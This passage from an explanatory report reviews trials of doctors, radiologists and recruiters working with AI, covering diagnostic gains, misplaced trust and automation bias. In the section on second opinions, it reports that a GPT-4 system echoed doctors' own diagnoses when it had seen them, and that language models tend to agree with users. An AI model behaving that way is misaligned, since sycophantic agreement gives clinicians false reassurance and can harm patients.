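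When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark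 room.

Even more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates how much human involvement reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the choice of what to do, which had a single correct answer. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

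Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use everyday language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

Newer models may do better with the public, but better diagnosis won't be enough if they don't get the facts they need. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. A chatbot could also ask before suggesting anything, and then give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities for the patient to choose from.

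## What happens when doctors work with a language model that diagnoses better than they do?

Doctors usually improve when they use a language model that diagnoses better than they do, but in the main trials so far they haven't outperformed the model alone. In one trial they gained almost nothing from a model that scored 18 points higher than they did, while in others they closed at least half of the gap between their score and the model's.

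### A strong model that barely helped

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The doctors practised or were training in internal, family or emergency medicine. Half could use only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half could also use GPT-4, through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data.

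The doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4.

These percentages are shares of the available marks, not of diagnoses that were correct. For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests to order. Graders who didn't know whose answers they were reading marked each grid out of 19, with three marks for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the evidence, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps.

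A doctor who lists three plausible diagnoses, gets the final diagnosis and next steps right, and earns half marks on the evidence scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. That is below the median for unaided doctors, even though the patient would have got the right diagnosis and tests. Blank boxes earn nothing, and a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave some blank, while a language model fills in every one. Some of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from thoroughness rather than better judgment.

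The scoring also makes it harder to tell whether GPT-4 helped with the diagnosis itself. The odds that a doctor's final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If 70% of unaided doctors' final diagnoses were at least partly right, that would mean about 82% with GPT-4. The trial can neither confirm nor rule out such a gain. The score for GPT-4 alone is also uncertain, because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, with an interval from 2 to 30.

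Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted GPT-4 badly. They had no training in how to use it, and 29 of the 50 used such chatbots less than once a month or had never tried one. Those who used them more often gained five points from GPT-4 and the rest gained none, but with so few doctors this difference could easily be chance. Goh and colleagues propose training doctors, building ready-made prompts into hospital software, or having the chatbot point out findings that don't fit the doctor's diagnoses. These ideas are plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any explanation for the lack of gain.

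### Giving the doctors a better system

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases, grid and marking scheme in *From tool to teammate*, but changed the software. The 70 doctors used a version of GPT-4 with a long fixed prompt instead of an ordinary chatbot, so they only had to paste in the case. The system listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could also produce a table that set its diagnoses beside the doctor's, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each one. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

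The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors to one of two workflows:

- **AI first.** Twenty-seven doctors pasted in the case at the start and saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their own answers. They could ask for the comparison table afterwards.
- **AI second.** Forty-three doctors first answered with their usual resources. They then pasted in the case together with their answers, saw the AI's analysis and the table, and either kept their answers or revised them.

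Doctors scored an average of 85% when they consulted the AI first, 82% when they consulted it second, and 75% without it. The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%, rounded to 90% in the abstract. The mean is the fairer comparison because the doctors' scores are also means. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored within two points of the AI's mean, but that mean is based on only 30 answers.

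The 75% is the average score for the AI-second doctors' first answers, given before they saw the AI's analysis, rather than the score of a separate group working without AI. These doctors knew they could revise their answers later, so they may have put less effort into the first ones, which would exaggerate the gain. However, unaided doctors scored close to 75% on the same cases in the earlier trial, so any such effect was probably small.

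Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the system's design. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain it. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the custom system, and the two trials recruited different people. In the later trial, 39% of the doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one.

It is also unclear which part of the design helped. The comparison table is the most original part, but doctors who saw it only on request did at least as well as those who saw it automatically. A simpler explanation is that the fixed prompt gave every doctor a complete analysis, regardless of their skill at using chatbots. That would be consistent with bad prompting having caused the earlier result.

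### When the AI has already seen the doctor's answer

The order of the opinions made no clear difference to the total score. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher, but the interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

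One possible reason is that doctors are more easily swayed by an opinion they see before forming their own. This helps when the AI diagnoses better than the doctors, as this one did. The same tendency would lower their scores if the AI were less accurate than they are, so the result doesn't justify showing the AI's opinion first in every setting.

The other possible reason is that the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. The prompt told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. In 58 examples drawn from two of the cases, Everett and colleagues compared the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses with the list from a doctor who had worked on the same case. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received that doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures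 were 52% and 24%. Language models often agree with their users too readily, partly because developers train them on ratings from people, who tend to prefer agreement.

This makes a second opinion less useful in a way the doctor can't see. Agreement between two diagnosticians is good evidence only if they worked independently, but a doctor who finds all three of their own diagnoses on the AI's list may well feel reassured. The list had five places, so an AI that repeated all three could add two others, which may be why the AI-second doctors still improved.

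The doctors improved most on the parts that matter most, the final diagnosis and next steps. These carry only four of the 19 marks but account for nearly half of the total gain. Scores on those four marks rose in 52 of the AI-second group's 146 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. In total, the doctors gained 102 marks and lost 13.

That is a good trade if all marks are equally important, but the marks don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. If a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis of a dangerous condition on the AI's advice, the harm could outweigh several small improvements. The doctors probably wouldn't have noticed the cases that got worse, since 97% of the AI-second group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues say hospitals need estimates of how often such losses happen and how serious they are before deciding whether to use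 the system.

### Kidney disease and treatment decisions

A trial on kidney disease fixed the AI's suggestions in advance to keep them independent of the doctors' answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, mostly in France. Three-quarters were kidney specialists. Each doctor worked on up to ten complex cases and could give three diagnoses per case. Fifty-three then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The other 44 worked without AI.

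Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three in 37.2% of answers without GPT-5 and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Although most of the doctors were specialists, they were far less accurate than the model, and using it closed about half of the gap.

Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded how the doctors responded to GPT-5's suggestions. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected it in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

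Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, 12 points less than the doctors without AI, although random assignment should have made the two groups roughly equal. The AI group may have been weaker by chance, or its members may not have tried as hard on answers they expected to revise. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better measure of what GPT-5 contributed than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Low first answers may also have inflated the gain in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used them as its baseline. In the kidney trial, the doctors without AI had no other reference material to consult, so part of the gain may have come from having any help at all.

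Treatment decisions are harder to mark because there is often no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, the best plan might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for someone with a short life expectancy. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a second trial by Goh and colleagues, tested 92 doctors on five such cases, which revealed information in stages. Experts had agreed beforehand what a good answer should contain. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors with only their usual resources scored 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

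Here the doctors got nearly all the benefit the model could offer. They used the same ordinary chatbot as in the first trial, in roughly the same months, and had only basic instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that untrained doctors can't prompt a chatbot well enough to benefit from it.

The scoring may have favored doctors who used GPT-4. Graders gave credit for good suggestions and did not deduct points for bad ones, so adding the chatbot's ideas could not lower a doctor's score. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference between doctors with and without GPT-4 to 3.7 points. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time had a smaller effect. In a separate analysis, graders rated 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of answers without it as potentially causing severe harm, so the extra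 suggestions don't seem to have made the plans more dangerous.

The table shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided doctors was closed in each trial when doctors used the AI. In the treatment trial, for example, the AI scored 8.0 points higher than the unaided doctors, and using it raised doctors' scores by 7.3 points, or 91% of that lead. The scores for the first trial are medians.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
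|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Treatment, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares in the last column are rough, especially for treatment, where the AI's lead over unaided doctors was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But none of the trials showed synergy, since the AI alone always scored highest. The average benefit in the pooled studies of physicians was small, but the benefit varied widely, and the first trial, probably the best known, had the smallest gain of the four.

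Training might also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in Pakistan of doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, a larger gain than in any of the trials above. But the trial compared doctors with and without AI, so it can't show how much of that gain came from the course.

### How far ahead is AI alone?

The models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a better guide to what AI can now do in simulated cases. It has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another's work. Microsoft published the results in *Science* in October 2026.

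*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with limited information and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. This is more demanding than working from a finished case summary. The researchers built the test from 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

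Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of those hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Without reference materials, the generalists were right on only 22% of the hard cases, according to Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24.

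The hard cases make the AI's lead look larger than it would be in a hospital, where a specialist or a team would handle them, a criticism Park attributes to the news site TechCrunch. It applies less to the emergency cases, where the AI was still 33 points ahead. Simulated cases in general may also overstate how well AI performs. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those comparisons must have used much weaker models than today's.

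The reported results compare the AI alone with doctors working without it. Park's account gives no score for doctors who used the system, so it doesn't show whether the system improves their diagnoses. Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with doctors', according to Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026).

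A lead this large makes it very hard for a doctor to improve on the AI's accuracy. If the doctors' errors and the AI's errors were unrelated, only the AI would be right in 53% of the hard cases, and only the doctor in 6%. To beat the AI, the two together would have to choose the right answer in about 90% of the hard cases where just one of them had it, and in about 82% of such emergency cases. When the kidney doctors were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they switched to the right answer less than half the time.

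Assistance can still help. A generalist who scores 47% alone on the emergency cases and accepts only half of the AI's corrections would rise to about 68%, assuming again that the errors are unrelated and that the doctor never gives up a right answer.

### Do patients benefit?

All of these trials used written cases, in which someone had already selected the relevant facts or would supply them on request. Real patients may describe their symptoms badly or not take their medicine, and they may recover regardless of what the doctor does. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model helps real patients.

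The trial ran in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, between April and July 2025. Most patients in clinics like these see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without an AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

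The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran automatically as the officer filled in the record, so nobody had to write a prompt. It showed its advice with a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants phoned patients after three days and again after 14. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which patients had seen an officer with AI.

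Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

The raw rates favour the officers without AI, while the adjusted result favours those with it. The two may differ because the groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return or get worse, the raw rates reflect which clinic people attended as well as the quality of their care. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and could still be due to chance, is weak evidence that the AI helped.

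The trial was also too small to show whether the AI reduced treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software. A rough calculation using their allowance for clustering suggests that a trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 0.77. They estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 fewer failures to one more. Hospitalisations and deaths were too rare to compare usefully, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other.

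The AI had a clearer effect on the officers' records. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the AI more highly (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71, both highly significant). But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better-written plan doesn't prove that the patient received better care.

The researchers found little change in the specific treatments they looked at. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment with the AI and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI also made no clear difference to how officers prescribed malaria drugs or diagnosed high blood pressure. The fever and malaria comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents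 it cost to run the model.

Robert Korom and colleagues got more encouraging results from an earlier study, run in 2025 in the same network of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as a quality-improvement study of 40,000 visits with an almost identical tool. Korom's team found that the tool made records more complete, brought care closer to clinical standards and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The better ratings in the later trial fit with those findings. The studies conflict only if fewer errors should have made a visible difference to patients within two weeks.

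About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the AI, so there was little room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of finding a condition like high blood pressure early. Agweyu and colleagues add that these clinics already had regular audits and feedback for staff, so the same tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards.

Another reason is that the officers often didn't act on the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert, and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in only 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel found no justification for the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice.

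Most of these decisions can't have been outright refusals. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, so were at least 484 decisions in which the officer followed some or all of the advice. Because nearly all of the advice was sound, the usual mistake was probably to act on only part of it. Following the advice fully could have helped patients most at visits with red alerts, where the AI had flagged something as seriously wrong.

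## How does misplaced trust make the team worse?

People misplace their trust in an AI when they disregard its good advice (under-reliance) or accept its bad advice (over-reliance). Both mistakes make decisions less accurate, and the same person can make both within an hour. The clinical officers in Kenya relied on an AI too little, usually acting on only part of its sound advice. An experiment with radiologists helps explain why professionals do this, and why more trust wouldn't necessarily fix it.

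### What radiologists did with an AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's history and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible abnormality and said whether they would follow it up.

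Most participants reviewed each patient's case only once. But 68 read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its prediction changed a participant's opinion of the same patient.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The researchers compared it with the radiologists by AUC, the chance of giving a higher probability to a random patient with the abnormality than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with theirs scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's didn't.

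They didn't manage to combine the two themselves. When they saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the right answer. The patient's history did reduce their average error, by 4%. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

That average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. The radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had already been confident that nothing was there. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

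Agarwal and colleagues defined the correct answer as the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. This may slightly overstate the benefit of the history, since anyone who reads it shares more information with the five experts. The findings about the AI are more robust, because they held under several other definitions of the correct answer and when cases where the experts' average was close to 50% were dropped.

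### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It works with odds, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, or 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, or 4. Written without logarithms, the model is

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own odds})^{d} \times (\text{strength of the AI's evidence})^{b}$$

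The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the abnormality than if the patient doesn't. For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1. For the radiologists, d was 0.88 but b was only 0.26, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by about 1.4.

Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. The AI made some readings worse because the radiologists also made a separate error, treating its evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone couldn't explain the harm, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves.

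Suppose one patient in five has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags pneumonia because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counts it as a second, independent finding multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. With the weight that the real radiologists gave the AI, the estimate would be 59%, so here their underweighting makes the error smaller.

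Ignoring the overlap can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 100 of the 1,000, and half of those with a shadow are ill, so each of them has a 50% chance of being ill. The AI puts the chance for one of them at 30%. Taken alone, that looks like evidence of illness, because it is three times the 10% rate in the whole group.

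But the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is present. Of the 100 patients with the shadow, it gives 40 a probability of 30%, and only 10 of those 40 (25%) are ill. (The AI also gives 30% to 10 patients without the shadow, of whom five are ill, so its 30% is accurate overall.) The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 50% to 25%. Treating the AI's evidence as independent of the shadow raises the estimate to 79%, or to 59% with the real radiologists' weights.

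The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although using the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues found that in cases where ignoring the overlap moves estimates in the wrong direction, the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using it correctly would have reduced the error by 0.085.

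Radiologists revised their estimates downwards when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This is inconsistent with one alternative explanation, that they revise only upwards because they fear being sued for a missed finding.

So telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates worse. In the second example, full trust would move the estimate from 59% to 79%, further from the truth. Radiologists would have to learn when the AI's prediction adds to what they already know, which is much harder to teach. Agarwal and colleagues think that, unless they learn this, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

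### Aversion and appreciation

The radiologists who underweighted the AI had seen its record and 50 examples of its work, and only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate. Plain dislike of algorithms doesn't seem to explain much of their behaviour, though it does exist and psychologists have studied it directly.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They asked participants to bet on forecasts, such as how well business students would do, made either by a statistical model or by a person (often the participant). Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen the results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They forgave human errors more easily than the model's.

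In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because the participants had different experiences and faced different choices. Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also fairly willing to use the model if they hadn't seen it perform. People seem to start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose faith quickly when it falls short.

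People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it too little weight against their own opinion. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

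Aversion to algorithms is most likely among people who, like doctors and judges, have expertise, an opinion of their own and the chance to see the algorithm fail. If the algorithm is mediocre, they will see it fail often. This complicates the case for outcome feedback, which seemed to help in the pooled experiments, because seeing the right answers can teach people where an algorithm goes wrong or discourage them from using it at all.

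### Why people check a reliable AI less

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

People have some reason to check an AI less when it is more accurate, because each check is less likely to find a mistake. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 10, a person who checks 100 cases will have the chance to catch about 10 mistakes. If it is wrong in one out of 200, the same 100 checks will usually turn up one mistake or none.

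Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A right decision is worth 1 to the worker. Checking a case always reveals the right answer but takes effort, valued at C, so it yields 1 − C. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and yields the probability that the AI is right. The worker therefore checks only cases where the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.1 and every case is equally hard for the AI. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the worker checks everything and the team makes no mistakes. If the employer replaces it with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the worker stops checking and the team gets 5% of cases wrong. The team is therefore less accurate with the better AI, and it would need a perfect AI to make no mistakes again.

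The worker's choice in this example is reasonable, because saving 0.1 in effort matters more to them than the 5% of decisions they now get wrong. But in a hospital, the clinician does the checking and the patient is harmed by mistakes, so a check may be well worth doing for the patient even when it isn't worth the clinician's time.

In this model, algorithm aversion improves decisions because people who underrate the AI keep checking it. This result follows from the assumption that a check always finds the right answer, which Dell'Acqua made to keep the mathematics simple. If a clinician who checks carefully is right only 80% of the time and goes with their own answer, checking an AI that is right 95% of the time makes decisions worse.

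### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), giving 27 radiologists advice that they presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked. The supposed AI suggested the right rating for all of the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

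| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms where the AI was wrong. They also disagreed with its correct ratings nearly a fifth of the time. Across all 40 mammograms, these figures mean that the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70%, so the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would have done better by copying it.

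The radiologists always had the AI's suggestion, so the results don't show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas.

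The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The screen didn't label these mammograms as normal, but the readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47).

False alarms from the AI did less harm. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. This may be because each mark came with a score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked areas with scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did after seeing those low scores.

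The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the set, so the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In practice, the damage depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it missed 10 in every 100, a fall of 32 percentage points in the readers' sensitivity on those 10 would mean about three more missed cancers. The readers would make up for this if the AI's marks raised their sensitivity on the other 90 by about 3.6 points. An AI that causes automation bias can therefore still be worth having overall, although the women whose cancers it misses would be better off without it.

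### Ear infections and a made-up AI

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested less specialised staff in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In Sweden, 259 general practitioners, trainees and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities attributed to an AI but made up by one of the researchers. The fictitious AI was right on 18 photographs and wrong on three.

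With the AI's help, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The table separates the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Clinical experience | AI right: unaided | AI right: assisted | AI wrong: unaided | AI wrong: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
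| Everyone | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |

The table shows that the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points on the three photographs where the AI's suggestions were wrong, more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions didn't mislead these doctors. They started with more right answers than the students, so they lost a smaller proportion of them (about a third, compared with half). These figures are rough because they come from only 34 doctors and three photographs, which were also harder than the rest even without the AI.

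Participants were about as willing to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong (1,530 decisions), they switched to the right answer 51% of the time. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right (322 decisions), they gave up the right answer 54% of the time.

When either the participant or the AI was right, but not both, the final answer was correct half the time (q = 50% in the earlier formula). To beat the AI, the team would have needed to be correct in 83% of these cases. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right in far more of them than the participant was. Participants also changed 284 correct answers that the AI had agreed with, which suggests that some participants were guessing.

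These doctors and students relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. Telling them to trust it more would have corrected some of the 746 wrong answers they kept when the AI was right, but would also have made them lose some of the 148 right answers they kept when it was wrong. With an AI this accurate, the team would gain more right answers than it lost, but this would only move its score closer to the AI's own 86%.

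### Did recruiters do better with a weaker AI?

If a strong AI makes people careless, a weaker one might produce a better team. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview. The recruiters were to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's actual ability.

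He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with a weaker AI that was right about 75% of the time, with a stronger one that was right about 85% of the time, or with a perfect one. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier experiment. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They did four practice applications alone and eight with the AI, learning the right answer after each, and then did the 32 that counted without feedback.

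Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision, which gave a second score from 1 (wrong every time and extremely confident) to 10 (right every time and extremely confident). The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the results for recruiters without AI.

| AI | Correct decisions | Score including confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
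| Weaker (75%) | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Stronger (85%) | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a highly significant difference. This is good evidence that people look harder when they expect an AI to make mistakes. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application, which didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

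The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. Their lead of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their 0.21-point lead on the score that includes confidence is borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The extra correct decisions can account for at most 0.09 points of that lead, so most of it comes from how confident the recruiters were when they were right or wrong.

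Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit. The weaker AI raised their share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is poor but hurts when it is perfect.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the experiment, famous for showing over-reliance, also shows a lot of under-reliance. The stronger AI alone was right 85% of the time, about 10 points more than either team, so the recruiters who had it would have done best to accept all its answers. Even those with the perfect AI, who knew it was almost never wrong, overruled it about 15% of the time.

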